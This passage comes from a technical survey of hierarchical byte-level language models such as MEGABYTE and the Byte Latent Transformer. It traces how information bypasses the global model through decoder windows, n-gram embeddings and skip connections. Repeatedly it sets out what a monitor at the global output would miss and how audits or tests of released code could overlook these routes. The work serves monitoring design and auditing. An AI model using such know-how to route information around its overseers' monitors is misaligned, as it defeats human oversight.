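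Each decoder layer uses information from only one patch back, but the distance grows with the number of layers. The first layer's states for "cat " can contain information about "the ", and the second layer's states for "sat." can then include that information too. After L layers, information can come from L patches back.

The exact distance depends slightly on r, the number of borrowed positions, for which neither version of the paper gives a value. If the padding works as in the basic model, the earliest byte that can affect a patch through the decoder lies

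(L − 1)P + r + 1

bytes before the start of that patch, for r up to P − 1. Borrowing the entire patch adds nothing to this distance, because the first position holds only padding and a slice of the global output. The maximum is therefore LP.

| Model | Local layers | Patch size | Reach with r = 1 | Maximum reach | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 18 | 8 | 138 bytes | 144 bytes | 8,192 bytes |
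| Audio | 12 | 32 | 354 bytes | 384 bytes | 524,288 bytes |
| ImageNet256 | 12 | 192 | 2,114 bytes | 2,304 bytes | 196,608 bytes |

The missing value of r thus has little effect on how far the bypass can reach. It has more effect on how much information the bypass can carry, because with r = 1 all the information it carries has to fit into the states of one position per layer.

The maximum for arXiv papers is close to the 127 bytes that LOCAL64's decoder can reach. Maliyawala and Lisal list their cross-patch window as a difference from MEGABYTE, whose local attention they say stays inside the patch. That is true of the basic model, but with cross-patch attention, MEGABYTE's decoder reaches slightly further than theirs because it has 18 layers instead of two.

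The audio has 32,000 bytes per second, so the bypass covers at most 12 milliseconds of a context of about 16 seconds. The images are 256 by 256 pixels, with three bytes per pixel. Each patch is a block of eight by eight pixels, and the model reads the blocks row by row, from left to right, so the previous patch is usually the block immediately to the left. The block directly above is 32 patches back, farther than a 12-layer decoder can reach, so its pixels can affect the prediction only through the global model.

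Cross-patch attention also gives information a second way to bypass g(k), through older global outputs, as in LOCAL64. The decoder's input at each position contains a slice of the global output for that position's patch, so the states it attends to in "cat " contain information from g2.

In the arXiv model, this route gives the decoder indirect access to the 18 global outputs before the current one, which can contain information from thousands of bytes back. The 144-byte limit therefore applies only to information that never enters the global model.

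A monitor would need to track g(k) and all the borrowed keys and values. Each borrowed position has a key of 1,024 numbers and a value of 1,024 numbers in each of 18 layers, or 36,864 numbers in total, while the global output has 2,048. Alternatively, the monitor could use the text of the last 18 patches and the global outputs for those patches and the current one, since the decoder computes all its states from them.

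A test for this bypass can miss it by changing the wrong byte. If the padding is the same as in the basic model, the decoder never reads the last byte of the previous patch, so changing the space in "cat " would have no direct effect, while changing the "a" could. If the short formula is taken literally, the decoder would read the space at the first position of "sat.", so changing the space could have a direct effect too. A tester who doesn't know how the padding was implemented should change each byte of the previous patch in turn.

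### What happened when the parts were removed

Yu and colleagues measured the importance of each part with an ablation, removing one part and retraining the model. They used arXiv papers, recorded speech and ImageNet256, a set of photographs. For each kind of data, they matched the models' processing time per byte, mainly by changing the number of layers, and trained the models on the same amount of data. The table gives the results in bits per byte.

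| Model | arXiv papers | Audio | ImageNet256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.6871 | 3.477 | 3.158 |
| Without cross-patch attention | 0.6781 | 3.481 | 3.259 |
| Without the global model | 1.373 | 3.659 | 3.181 |
| Without the local decoder | 1.263 | 5.955 | 4.768 |

The second row shows the strict design, because removing cross-patch attention leaves the basic model. The full model in the first row has a bypass, so its results on images and audio don't show how well a model performs when all information between patches must pass through the global output.

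On arXiv papers, removing the bypass improved the score by 1.3 percent. Removing the global model nearly doubled the bits per byte. The decoder alone can't make up for that loss because it can't access most of the 8,192-byte context.

The improvement may not be real. The scores 0.6871 and 0.6781 have the same digits in a different order, which could be a copying error. The paper's main comparison also reports 0.678 on arXiv papers for a model listed at the full model's size, while the ablation gives the full model 0.6871. Either way, the strict model did at least as well as the one with a bypass.

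On images, cross-patch attention mattered more than the global model. Removing it raised the bits per byte by 0.101, while removing the global model raised them by only 0.023. Yu and colleagues write that removing either the local or the global model caused a "substantial increase" on all three datasets, but removing the global model caused an increase of only 0.7 percent on images, which is hardly substantial. A likely explanation is that a pixel's colour depends heavily on its neighbours. At the left edge of a block, the nearest known pixels are in the previous patch, where cross-patch attention can read them directly. The experiment didn't test this.

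On audio, removing cross-patch attention increased bits per byte by 0.004, while removing the global model increased it by 0.182, so letting information bypass the global model made very little difference there.

### How far the ablation can be trusted

Yu and colleagues matched the models by processing time, so the models differ in size. After removing cross-patch attention from the arXiv model, they used the time saved to add three layers to the global model and six to the local decoder. The strict model had 1.27 billion parameters, against 1.02 billion for the full one. This is the right comparison for a designer with a fixed compute budget, and it suggests that a strict model of text needs no extra processing time. But it doesn't show that the full model made no use of cross-patch attention, because the strict model's extra layers may have compensated for the loss. Measuring the influence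 of cross-patch attention would require blocking it in the trained full model and leaving everything else unchanged.

On images, the model without cross-patch attention did worse than the full model even though it was larger, with 406 million parameters compared with 250 million. This difference in size makes the result more convincing.

The results without the global model are harder to interpret, because Yu and colleagues don't state whether this variant kept cross-patch attention. The scores suggest that it did. Without either route, the decoder would have to predict the first byte of every patch with no context. In English text, letter frequencies alone leave roughly four bits of uncertainty per character. If the first byte took four bits, the other seven would have to average about one bit each to reach the reported 1.373 bits per byte, using at most seven earlier bytes. Yu and colleagues'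 ordinary byte-level transformer averaged 0.816 on these papers with a context of up to 1,024 bytes. A decoder with almost no context is very unlikely to come so close.

The image results support the same conclusion. A decoder with neither route would have no information about any other block, so it would be strange for it to score 3.181 when a model that kept its global model and lost only cross-patch attention scored 3.259.

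The paper's list of model sizes still gives the audio and image variants a global model of the same size as in the full model. This may be an error, since the corresponding entry for arXiv has no global model. If the list is correct, however, the small loss on images doesn't show that the decoder can do without the global model. The loss from removing cross-patch attention doesn't depend on whether the list is correct.

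The paper also reports that, on a collection of old books, predictions kept improving as the text went on, up to the full context of 8,192 bytes. Information from thousands of bytes back can't reach the prediction through the decoder alone, so this improvement must come from the global model. The measurement doesn't show whether the information arrived in the current global output or in an older one.

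A later experiment by Slagle suggests that the global model is important for text mainly because the local decoder's reach is so short. Slagle trained MEGABYTE and a plain byte-level transformer, which has a sliding attention window but no patches or global model, with equal compute and compared the best of many sizes of each. The plain transformer did slightly better on arXiv papers (0.818 bits per byte against 0.822) and computer code (0.560 against 0.570), and slightly worse on old books (1.089 against 1.083). Its window spanned as many bytes as the model's internal vectors had dimensions, and its many layers extended its reach further. A local decoder with windows that long could take over much of the global model's work, and a monitor at the global output would then miss more of what passes between patches.

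## Other models with patch-by-patch decoding, and what the limit costs

Four other published designs decode text patch by patch, as the basic form of MEGABYTE does. Their equations keep the local decoder inside its patch, though one detail in Multiscale Byte Language Models is doubtful. But the models that Aleph Alpha released in 2026, based on its own design, have local modules that read across word boundaries, so information can bypass the global model. Designers have a reason to allow this, because a small decoder makes worse predictions when the global output it uses is several bytes old. It is harder to establish how much confining the decoder to its patch adds to that loss.

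### Designs that keep the decoder inside its patch

*Block Transformer* (Ho, Bae and colleagues, 2024) groups ordinary tokens instead of bytes, with four tokens to a block in its main models. A block corresponds to a patch, and the three modules divide the work as in MEGABYTE. The decoder processes each block independently, and the global output is "the sole source of information on previous input blocks". The model converts that output into a few prefix vectors, which the decoder processes before any token of the block, so it can predict the first token without taking a token from the previous block as input.

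Block Transformer passes both tests described earlier. Changing an earlier block while holding the global outputs fixed changes nothing that the decoder reads. The software also keeps little between blocks, because it can discard the decoder's keys and values as soon as a block is complete. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the decoder's cache holds only a few positions instead of 2,048. The decoder can also skip all of a long prompt except the most recent block.

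The hierarchical model in *From Characters to Tokens* follows the three strict equations given earlier. Its patches are the tokens of an existing tokenizer, each with an end marker so the decoder can signal that a patch is complete. A second round of compression merges frequent pairs of bytes until every patch has at most ten symbols. The software pads the patches to equal length and runs the local modules on each one separately.

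A footnote suggests avoiding the padding by joining the patches into one sequence and using a sliding window, with a mask to keep the patches separate. If a programmer left out the mask, the decoder would read across patch boundaries, as LOCAL64's does.

The equations also appear to contain an indexing error. They define the global state for patch t so that it excludes patch t, then give the decoder the state for patch t − 1. Taken literally, this means the decoder predicts "sat." from a state that depends on "the " but not on "cat ". Whether or not the index is corrected, information from earlier patches must still pass through the global model.

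### Several global models in a row

Egli, Manica and Born (2025), in *Multiscale Byte Language Models*, extend MEGABYTE to any number of stages. The last stage is a local decoder, and the earlier stages are global models, each working on smaller patches than the one before. One three-stage model with 350 million parameters could train on sequences of five million bytes using a single GPU.

Their smallest example has 30 bytes. The first stage relates five groups of six bytes, the second relates the three pairs within each group, and the local stage predicts the two bytes of each pair. As in MEGABYTE, the code treats each group as a separate batch entry, so the second stage never connects pairs from different groups.

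The route between two pairs therefore depends on where they are:

bytes 1–2 → second stage → local stage → bytes 3–4

bytes 5–6 → first stage → second stage → local stage → bytes 7–8

Both routes pass through the second stage's output, so this output is the cut. The first stage is also a global model, but a monitor on it alone would miss everything that passes between pairs in the same group.

The batch arrangement prevents the stages from passing information between patches, whatever kind of network they contain. Egli and colleagues use both transformers and Mamba, a recurrent network. A Mamba stage would normally carry its state from one patch to the next, but here the state resets for each batch entry.

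It is unclear how the model predicts the first byte of a patch. According to the text, every patch begins with a trainable start vector that doesn't receive the output of the stage above, and the model removes all the start positions except the very first before calculating the training error. If both statements apply to the local stage, the model has to predict the first byte of a patch from the last position of the previous patch. The decoder has read that previous patch directly at this point, so information would bypass the global model for one byte per patch. But the equations drop the last element of each patch to make room for the start vector, which suggests there is no bypass, because the decoder would never read a complete patch. It would be worth checking the released code before assuming that these models have no bypass.

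### The Aleph Alpha models

*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025) describes Aleph Alpha's original design, which splits text at spaces and keeps each space with the word before it. "The cat sat." is therefore split into the patches "The ", "cat " and "sat.". The encoder reads each word separately, in both directions, and produces one vector for it. For the last word, the decoder reads the global output g3 followed by "s", "a", "t" and the full stop, then predicts an end-of-word marker. Both modules are patch-confined, so g3 is a cut, meaning that information from earlier words can reach the decoder only through g3.

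An encoder confined to one word at a time always gives a word the same vector, whatever comes before it, so the software can compute the vectors of common words once and store them. Neitemeier and colleagues point out that SpaceByte's sliding windows prevent this.

*A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (2026) describes Aleph Alpha's released models, which have up to 70 billion parameters. Two of them reuse the large network from Meta's Llama 3.1 as their global model. The abstract outlines the same three modules as the original design, so someone who read only the abstract could easily assume that the local modules were still confined to individual patches.

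The configuration tables show otherwise. They list the attention type of both local modules as causal and local, with a window of 768 bytes. The encoder runs over the whole byte sequence before the model divides it into words, so the window crosses word boundaries. This alone would be early mixing and would leave the cut intact. But the decoder also starts from the encoder's byte-level states, which makes a skip connection:

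"cat " → encoder states → local decoder → "sat."

The change in the encoder helps explain why this connection is possible. Neitemeier and colleagues gave their decoder plain character embeddings because an encoder that reads in both directions would have leaked later characters. The released encoder uses only preceding text, so its states can be passed to the decoder without this leak.

The encoder has six layers and the decoder four. Information can travel about 7,700 bytes through the local modules alone, according to the formula for stacked windows, or over 900 words at eight bytes per word. These models also fail the memory test, because their serving software manages two key-value caches, one for words and one for bytes. An overseer who had approved the 2025 design based on its equations would have to review the released models from scratch.

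### Why predictions get worse late in a patch

The main reason to strengthen the local modules is patch lag, the gap between the text so far and the text that the global output reflects. This gap averages 1.5 bytes with four-byte patches and 7.5 bytes with sixteen-byte patches.

A patch-confined decoder can read the missing bytes directly, so lag doesn't deprive it of information. But interpreting those bytes in context is difficult for a small network.

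Yu and colleagues found that MEGABYTE's error rises towards the end of each patch, which they attribute to greater reliance on the weaker local model. The text itself is unlikely to be the cause, because with fixed patch boundaries, late bytes should be no harder to predict, on average, than early ones.

Their remedy, strided inference, runs the whole model twice, with the patch boundaries in the second run shifted by half a patch. Each byte's prediction comes from the run in which that byte falls in the first half of a patch. On a collection of old books, this reduced the error from 0.9079 to 0.8926 bits per byte, or 1.7 percent, with twice the computation. Overlapping the stretches of text that the model reads, so that fewer bytes have little context, reduced the error to 0.8918 with the same amount of computation. Combining the two methods reduced it to 0.8751 with four times the original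 computation.

Strided inference gives information no new way to bypass the global model. With eight-byte patches, it uses only predictions for which a decoder confined to its patch has read at most three bytes directly, so the improvement comes from relying more on the global model's output. A monitor would have to read that output from both runs.

### Refreshing the global output

Scratchpad Patching, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in May 2026, also reduces lag by running the global model more often. Partway through a patch, the model combines the bytes so far into a temporary patch vector, called a scratchpad, and sends it through the global model. The decoder uses the refreshed output until the next scratchpad or the end of the patch. A scratchpad can use information from completed earlier patches, but no other patch or scratchpad can use information from it, so the software can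 delete it after use and keep the global model's cache as small as before.

A small prediction network on top of the encoder estimates how uncertain the next byte is, and the model creates a scratchpad only when that estimate exceeds a threshold. With eight-byte patches, the global model then runs about once every three bytes.

Zheng and colleagues trained models of about two billion parameters on roughly 400 billion bytes of text, code and mathematics. The table gives two percentages for fixed patches, the average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and the share of short programming problems in the MBPP benchmark that the models solved in one attempt. A plain byte-level model without patches scored 54.1% on the multiple-choice benchmarks and 26.3% on MBPP.

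| Patch size | Multiple choice, no scratchpads | Multiple choice, scratchpads | MBPP, no scratchpads | MBPP, scratchpads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes | 52.9 | 56.2 | 28.1 | 31.9 |
| 8 bytes | 52.2 | 53.8 | 24.1 | 32.1 |
| 16 bytes | 48.0 | 54.2 | 18.2 | 27.5 |

Part of the improvement comes from extra computation, since scratchpads increased training computation by 74 percent for eight-byte patches. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared models with equal training computation. Scratchpads matched or improved the results for three of the four ways of placing boundaries, but worsened them for boundaries learned as in H-Net. Each model was trained only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

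None of these models is patch-confined, since the encoder and decoder attend to every earlier byte and the decoder receives the encoder's states directly. Yet the model with sixteen-byte patches did much worse than the plain byte-level model until it had scratchpads. Full access to earlier bytes did not make up for running the large network too rarely. When a patch-confined model predicts poorly late in a patch, confinement may therefore not be the cause.

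A patch-confined decoder could use scratchpads too, although Zheng and colleagues don't test this combination. The refreshed outputs would still come from the global model, so information from earlier patches would reach the decoder only through that model. But the decoder's earlier positions in the patch would hold older outputs, so the monitor would need to read every output since the patch began.

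Full attention in the local modules also uses more memory than confined attention would. Zheng and colleagues estimate that, with eight-byte patches, the caches of the encoder, global model and decoder are equal in size and together take up a third as much memory as the plain byte-level model's cache. The global model's cache alone would take up a ninth as much.

### Two hybrids from late 2026

LOCAL64 and TurboMamba both keep part of the strict design and add a short route for recent text. In LOCAL64 (November 2026), this route is the decoder's sliding window, which reaches back 127 bytes. The window matters most at the first byte of a patch, where a decoder confined to its patch would have read no text but LOCAL64's first layer can already use the last 64 bytes.

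Maliyawala and Lisal compared LOCAL64 only with a token-based model, which made better predictions overall. The gap narrowed from 0.113 bits per byte after two billion bytes of training to 0.048 after ten billion. After equal fine-tuning on tasks such as counting or reversing letters, LOCAL64 scored 53.7 percent and the token-based model 40.0 percent. On a set of factual questions, LOCAL64 scored 7.0 percent and the token-based model 16.5 percent. Maliyawala and Lisal didn't vary the size of the decoder's window or the number of layers, so none of these figures shows what the window contributes.

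*TurboMamba*, from October 2026, starts from a confined design and adds to it. The model works on blocks of four tokens, with a Mamba network as the global model and a small transformer as the decoder. Its three additions are:

- The decoder reads the last token of the previous block, which creates a bypass one token long.
- A small network adjusts the decoder's final state before the model converts it into probabilities. This uses only what the decoder already has, so it opens no route.
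- The model counts how often each token occurs among the last 128 and mixes these frequencies into its prediction. This bypass spans 32 blocks.

The frequencies don't even pass through the decoder's layers. If p_vocab is the decoder's prediction and p_count the frequency of a token in recent text, the final probability is

p = (1 − α) p_vocab + α p_count,

where the model chooses the weight α at each position, up to a maximum of one half. Suppose that a name occurs four times in the last 128 tokens. Its frequency is 4/128, or 3.1 percent, so the model can give it a probability of 1.6 percent even if the decoder gives it none. A monitor on the global output would not detect this contribution. An overseer could recompute it from the text and the value of α, however, which makes it much easier to account for than a bypass through attention.

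Inspecting the decoder's cache would not reveal either route. The software clears the cache at the start of every block, as it would in a strict model, but keeps the last token and the recent counts elsewhere.

### How much confinement costs

To measure how much the limit hurts performance, an experimenter would have to train two models that differ only in whether the decoder can read earlier patches. Most published comparisons change other things as well.

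Ho and colleagues report the least favourable results for a confined model. With 302 million parameters outside the embeddings, Block Transformer had a loss of 2.445, against 2.224 for an ordinary transformer of the same size (lower is better). It needed 1.2 billion parameters to beat the ordinary model, with a loss of 2.188. At that size, it still generated tokens about twelve times as fast as the ordinary model and used a quarter of the memory per text, because it cached so little. The ordinary transformer runs all its layers on every token, while Block Transformer runs about half of its network only once per four tokens. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference in quality to this reduced computation, but the comparison can't separate the effect of less computation from any effect of confinement.

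The same problem affects Egli and colleagues' finding that single-stage models beat hierarchical ones whenever the text fits in memory. A single-stage model has neither patches nor confinement, so the result shows only how much the two together hurt performance.

In *From Characters to Tokens*, by contrast, the confined model scored best, at 1.11 bits per byte, compared with 1.14 for a model with boundaries at spaces and 1.16 for both a plain byte-level model and a token-based model. It used about an eighth of the byte-level model's computation. Its patches averaged only about four bytes, which keeps lag short, and the models also differed in size and in where they placed boundaries. The result is still good evidence that a confined model can be competitive at a small scale.

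TurboMamba comes closer to a controlled comparison because the study includes a version without the three additions. This plain model is confined and has the same number of layers and almost the same number of parameters. The additions reduced the error from 5.366 to 4.941 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the improvement was similar in all three training runs. This large gain doesn't measure how much confinement raises the error, because the study tested the additions only together and one of them has nothing to do with earlier blocks.

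Another result from the same study suggests that a memory of recent tokens would help almost any model of this kind. An ordinary transformer is not confined to a patch and can already read all the earlier text, yet adding a similar memory improved it from 5.290 to 5.001, about two thirds of TurboMamba's improvement. The models had only three million parameters and trained for at most three minutes per run, so they may have depended on repeated words far more than a large model would.

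Zheng and colleagues replaced full attention in the local modules with sliding windows, and predictions became only slightly worse. This is limited evidence that long-range direct access matters little when a global model is present. But even a short window usually covers several patches, so restricting attention to a single patch could worsen predictions more.

MEGABYTE's cross-patch ablation remains the most direct test, and its results differ between text, audio and images. LOCAL64 would be a convenient model for repeating the test on text, since the original took about 57 hours to train on one machine. An experimenter could stop the decoder's window at the edge of each patch, replace the preceding byte with a fixed start vector, and leave the data, patch size and layers unchanged.

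## Byte Latent Transformer: n-gram embeddings, sliding windows and the byte-level route

Two connections in the Byte Latent Transformer let information bypass the global model. The local decoder takes its starting states from the local encoder, which has already combined each byte with bytes from earlier patches, and the decoder's attention also crosses patch boundaries. In the published model sizes, information can travel about 3,600 to 5,100 bytes this way, compared with 127 in LOCAL64.

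### Embeddings that already contain earlier bytes

A single byte means little on its own, so Pagnoni and colleagues add information about the preceding bytes to each byte's embedding before any attention takes place. They use n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive bytes. For the byte b(i) at position i, the model takes the n-gram that ends there, for each n from three to eight:

gram(i, n) = [b(i − n + 1), …, b(i)]

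There are far too many n-grams to give each its own embedding (256^8, or about 18 quintillion, for n = 8). The model therefore has one table of 500,000 rows for each n, and a hash function, which is a fixed formula that turns any n-gram into a row number:

hash(i, n) = (b(i) + b(i − 1)·a + … + b(i − n + 1)·a^(n − 1)) mod 500,000

Here a is a ten-digit prime number. The full embedding of the byte is the average of its ordinary embedding, from a table A, and the six vectors from the n-gram tables T3 to T8:

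u(i) = (A[b(i)] + T3[hash(i, 3)] + … + T8[hash(i, 8)]) / 7

In "the cat sat.", the n-grams that end at the "s" of "sat." are "t s", "at s", "cat s", " cat s", "e cat s" and "he cat s". All six begin in an earlier patch. The 8-gram contains three bytes of "the ", all of "cat " and the "s".

Most n-grams cross a patch boundary when patches are short. With four-byte patches, all six n-grams cross one at the first and second bytes of a patch, five at the third and four at the fourth, so 21 of the 24 lookups cross a boundary.

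Different n-grams can share a row, so a single lookup conveys at most about 19 bits, while eight bytes can hold 64. The six lookups together can still convey a good deal about the last eight bytes.

Meta's released code takes n-grams from the whole input sequence, so they can cross patch boundaries. They can also cross document boundaries, although attention cannot, so during training an n-gram can include a few bytes from an unrelated document earlier in the same sequence. Even if all of BLT's attention were confined to single patches, the n-grams would still carry information between patches unless they were restricted too.

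### From bytes to patch vectors

The encoder has one transformer layer in all five model sizes that Pagnoni and colleagues list. Each byte attends to a window of 512 bytes, which "in general can cross the dynamic patch boundaries" but not document boundaries.

A cross-attention step then turns the byte states into patch vectors. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. The model builds each patch's query by taking the largest value in each dimension across the patch's byte states. A mask restricts the query to the bytes of its own patch, so this step adds no information from other patches. But the byte states already contain information from earlier patches. The state of the "c" in "cat " can contain information about "the ", and so can the patch vector e2.

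The paper's equations and text are inconsistent about what the byte states contain at this point. In the equations, the keys and values come from the preceding layer, which for the first layer means the embeddings u(i). Because the encoder has only one layer, a patch vector could then contain information about at most seven bytes before the patch, and the 512-byte window would have no effect on the global model. In the text, however, cross-attention comes after each transformer layer, as it does in Hugging Face's (2025) implementation of BLT. In that order, a patch vector can contain information about the 511 + 7 = 518 bytes before the patch.

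Either way, the encoder only mixes information between patches before the global model runs. If it passed on nothing except patch vectors, information from earlier patches could still reach the decoder only through the global model's output, as with MEGABYTE's convolutional encoder.

### Two connections around the global model

The encoder's byte states also go directly to the decoder. Instead of looking up embeddings of its own, the decoder starts from the states of the last encoder layer. This skip connection turns the early mixing into a bypass:

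"cat " → encoder state for "s" → local decoder → "a"

The decoder uses the state for "s" to predict the "a" that follows. That state can contain information about "cat " and "the " that never entered the global model, even if the decoder's attention stopped at the patch boundary. Even without attention in the encoder, the n-grams would give the decoder direct access to the seven bytes before the "s".

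The decoder's attention would let information bypass the global model even without the skip connection. Its layers also use a sliding window that crosses patch boundaries, so the decoder can attend to its own states for earlier patches, as LOCAL64's decoder can.

The decoder gets the global output through cross-attention before each of its transformer layers. According to Kallini and colleagues, a byte normally attends to the global model's output for the previous patch, but the last byte of a patch attends to the output for its own patch. This agrees with the one-patch delay. In the example, the letters of "cat " use g2, while the space at its end and the bytes "s", "a" and "t" use g3.

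The decoder's states for "cat " therefore contain information from g2, and later positions can read it from those states. As in LOCAL64, a fact can reach the decoder through an older global output even if the current one doesn't contain it.

### How far information can travel

Each layer with a 512-byte window extends the receptive field by 511 bytes, whether the layer belongs to the encoder or the decoder. The n-grams add seven more:

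reach = 511 × (encoder layers + decoder layers) + 7

The table applies this to the layer counts Pagnoni and colleagues give. It also shows the reach in patches, at an average of 4.5 bytes per patch.

| Model | Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Reach in bytes | Reach in patches | Decoder parameters | Global model parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M | 1 | 7 | 4,095 | 910 | 50 million | 470 million |
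| 1B | 1 | 9 | 5,117 | 1,137 | 113 million | 1 billion |
| 2B | 1 | 9 | 5,117 | 1,137 | 113 million | 2 billion |
| 4B | 1 | 9 | 5,117 | 1,137 | 113 million | 4.1 billion |
| 8B | 1 | 6 | 3,584 | 796 | 120 million | 6.4 billion |

These distances start from the latest byte the decoder has read, which is one place before the predicted byte. The 512-byte window is assumed to include the current byte, as it does in the one place where the count is explicit in Meta's mask code. If the window excludes the current byte, the reach is one byte longer per layer.

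In the experiments on model size, texts averaged about 8,000 bytes, so the bypass could cover about half of a text in the smallest model and nearly two thirds in the 1B to 4B models. Pagnoni and colleagues also trained an 8B model on a larger dataset with texts of about 16,000 bytes. Its bypass could cover 22 percent of a text.

The largest model has the shortest bypass because it has the fewest decoder layers. Its decoder is also a smaller part of the whole, since the global model has about nine times as many parameters as the decoder in the 400M model and 53 times as many in the 8B model. However, Pagnoni and colleagues used three encoder layers instead of one for models with patches averaging eight bytes, which adds 1,022 bytes to the reach.

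Information has to cross an entire window in every layer to travel the full distance, so the most distant bytes may have little influence even though they are inside the receptive field. Nearby text is much easier to use because a single attention step covers 511 earlier bytes, or more than a hundred patches.

The decoder may also be large enough to use this text well. The auxiliary language model that sets the patch boundaries has 100 million parameters and a 512-byte window, and it predicts bytes without a global model. The 1B model's decoder has slightly more parameters but a shorter context. Together with the encoder, it reaches back 5,117 bytes, while the auxiliary model's 14 layers reach back about 7,150.

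A complete cut would have to include a large part of the decoder's memory. In the 8B model, the global output is 4,096 numbers. If keys and values have the full width of the local modules, those for the 511 previous positions come to about 9.2 million numbers across the encoder layer and the six decoder layers. A monitor could instead use the text within reach and the global outputs that the decoder's earlier states depend on, which number about 680 and contain 2.8 million numbers.

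### What the released code does

All the available versions of BLT have a bypass, but they differ in how far it extends. As in the paper, Meta's model code takes the decoder's starting states from the encoder. It also applies a single window setting to both local modules, which helps to confirm the decoder's window, because Pagnoni and colleagues describe only the encoder's window in words and refer to the decoder's in a formula for compute. Meta's test configuration sets the window to 512 bytes, as in the paper, though Meta may have trained the released weights with a different setting.

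Whether the window applies depends on which routine computes the attention. Meta's mask code supports several. With xformers, it enforces the window. With FlexAttention, it creates an ordinary causal mask, so every byte can attend to all earlier bytes. With SDPA, the program stops with an error, but a user can override it and run the model with an ordinary causal mask. The same weights can therefore have a bypass of about 5,100 bytes with xformers and one as long as the text with an ordinary causal mask.

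Hugging Face added BLT to its Transformers library in September 2025, according to the documentation page *Byte Latent Transformer (BLT)* (2025). This version also passes the encoder's states to the decoder. It uses one causal mask without a window for both local modules, so even the first decoder layer can read the whole text. On inputs of up to 512 bytes, this mask allows the same connections as a 512-byte window, so testing only short prompts would not reveal that the two versions differ.

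In Hugging Face's code, the decoder's cross-attention reads global outputs, although the documentation describes it as "cross-attention back to the original byte sequence". The direct information about earlier bytes comes from the starting states and the decoder's self-attention to other byte positions. An auditor who relied on the documentation might block the cross-attention, which would cut off the global model and leave the bypass open.

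Listing what the software keeps in memory could be equally misleading. Hugging Face's code provides caches for the encoder and the decoder but none for the global model. The example in the documentation turns caching off, so neither local module would have stored keys and values, even though information can still bypass the global model.

Kallini and colleagues, who include several of BLT's original developers, describe a different decoder in their 2026 paper. It starts from plain byte embeddings, and its self-attention covers all earlier bytes; they mention no window. If this description is accurate, the skip connection from encoder to decoder is gone, and the encoder's n-grams and window only mix information before the global model. But the decoder can then read all the preceding text through its own attention.

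Kallini and colleagues probably use plain embeddings in their new models because the decoder learns to fill in masked bytes as well as predict the next one. The encoder processes only the unmasked text, so it produces no states for the masked positions, whereas an embedding table can supply a starting state for any symbol, including the mask. However, they describe plain embeddings as part of the original BLT, which contradicts both the 2024 paper and Meta's code.

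| Description or code | Decoder's starting states | Decoder's self-attention | Reach at 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Encoder states | 512-byte window | 5,117 bytes |
| Meta, with xformers | Encoder states | Window from the settings | 5,117 bytes if the window is 512 |
| Meta, with FlexAttention or SDPA | Encoder states | All earlier bytes | Whole text |
| Hugging Face | Encoder states | All earlier bytes | Whole text |
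| Kallini and colleagues | Plain byte embeddings | All earlier bytes | Whole text |

The reach of the two cross-attention steps also depends on a setting. By default, Meta's code connects each patch only with its own bytes in the encoder, and each byte with only one global output in the decoder. The 2024 paper's compute formula implies the same for the decoder, and Hugging Face's version allows nothing else. But Meta's test configuration sets a cross-attention window of 512 patches, which could let a patch vector draw directly on the bytes of hundreds of earlier patches, and a byte attend to hundreds of older global outputs. Information missing from the newest global output could then come from an older one, even in a decoder with no other connection to earlier patches.

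### What the ablations measure

Pagnoni and colleagues tested the n-gram tables with 1B models trained on 100 billion bytes. The table shows some of their results in bits per byte.

| N-gram sizes | Rows per table | Wikipedia | Web pages | Code | Training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.892 | 0.867 | 0.506 | 0.850 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 400,000 | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.491 | 0.834 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 400,000 | 0.844 | 0.851 | 0.483 | 0.832 |
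| 3 to 8 | 200,000 | 0.840 | 0.849 | 0.481 | 0.830 |
| 3 to 8 | 400,000 | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.478 | 0.826 |

The largest tables reduced the error on the training mix by 2.8 percent and on Wikipedia by 6.8 percent. Short n-grams helped slightly more than long ones. With the same total number of table entries (third and fourth rows), using all six n-gram sizes instead of three reduced the error on the training mix by only 0.002. The gains seem to level off with larger tables. In an 8B model, going from 500,000 hashes to 300,000 changed the result by 0.001 after 15,000 training steps.

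These results show that the n-gram tables are useful, but not how much of the benefit comes from information that crosses patch boundaries, because an n-gram often includes bytes from the current patch as well. The tables also add about 2.5 billion parameters (six tables of 400,000 rows, with 1,024 numbers per row), more than the global model has. Pagnoni and colleagues count a table lookup as requiring no computation, so their comparison does not adjust for this extra capacity.

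The results also do not show which route the useful information takes. N-grams affect both the patch vectors, which go to the global model, and the byte states, which go directly to the decoder. To separate the two routes, an experimenter could keep the n-grams in the encoder but start the decoder from plain embeddings. Cutting off every n-gram at the patch boundary, while keeping the tables the same size, would show how much the n-grams contribute by crossing patch boundaries.

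A second ablation split ten local layers between the encoder and the decoder in different ways. Without n-gram embeddings, five layers in each did better than one encoder layer and nine decoder layers, with 0.843 bits per byte on the training mix compared with 0.850. With n-gram embeddings, the one-and-nine split did better, with 0.822 compared with 0.844. The embeddings improved the one-and-nine split by 0.028 and barely changed the even split. A plausible explanation is that n-gram embeddings and extra encoder layers both relate a byte to its immediate neighbours, so a model with the embeddings can use the layers better in the decoder.

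The formula counts encoder and decoder layers equally, so every model in this comparison has the same receptive field, apart from the seven bytes that the n-grams add. The even split and the one-and-nine split with n-grams have exactly the same receptive field, yet their results differ by 0.022. The size of the receptive field is therefore a poor guide to how well a model uses the information within it.

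The third ablation tested cross-attention, again in 1B models trained on 100 billion bytes. Without cross-attention, the error on the training mix was 0.866. Adding it to the last encoder layer and the first decoder layer reduced the error to 0.861. Using it in every decoder layer reduced the error further, to 0.846, which suggests that repeated access to the global output helps the decoder. Cross-attention in the encoder made little difference, and without pooled starting queries it made results worse overall.

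The model without cross-attention still has a global model, and in Meta's code its decoder receives a copy of the global output at each byte position, so the comparison shows only the benefit of a better connection to that output. MEGABYTE's developers trained a version without the global model, but Pagnoni and colleagues report no such experiment for BLT, so there is no measure of how well its local modules would do alone.

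### Evidence from copying and spelling

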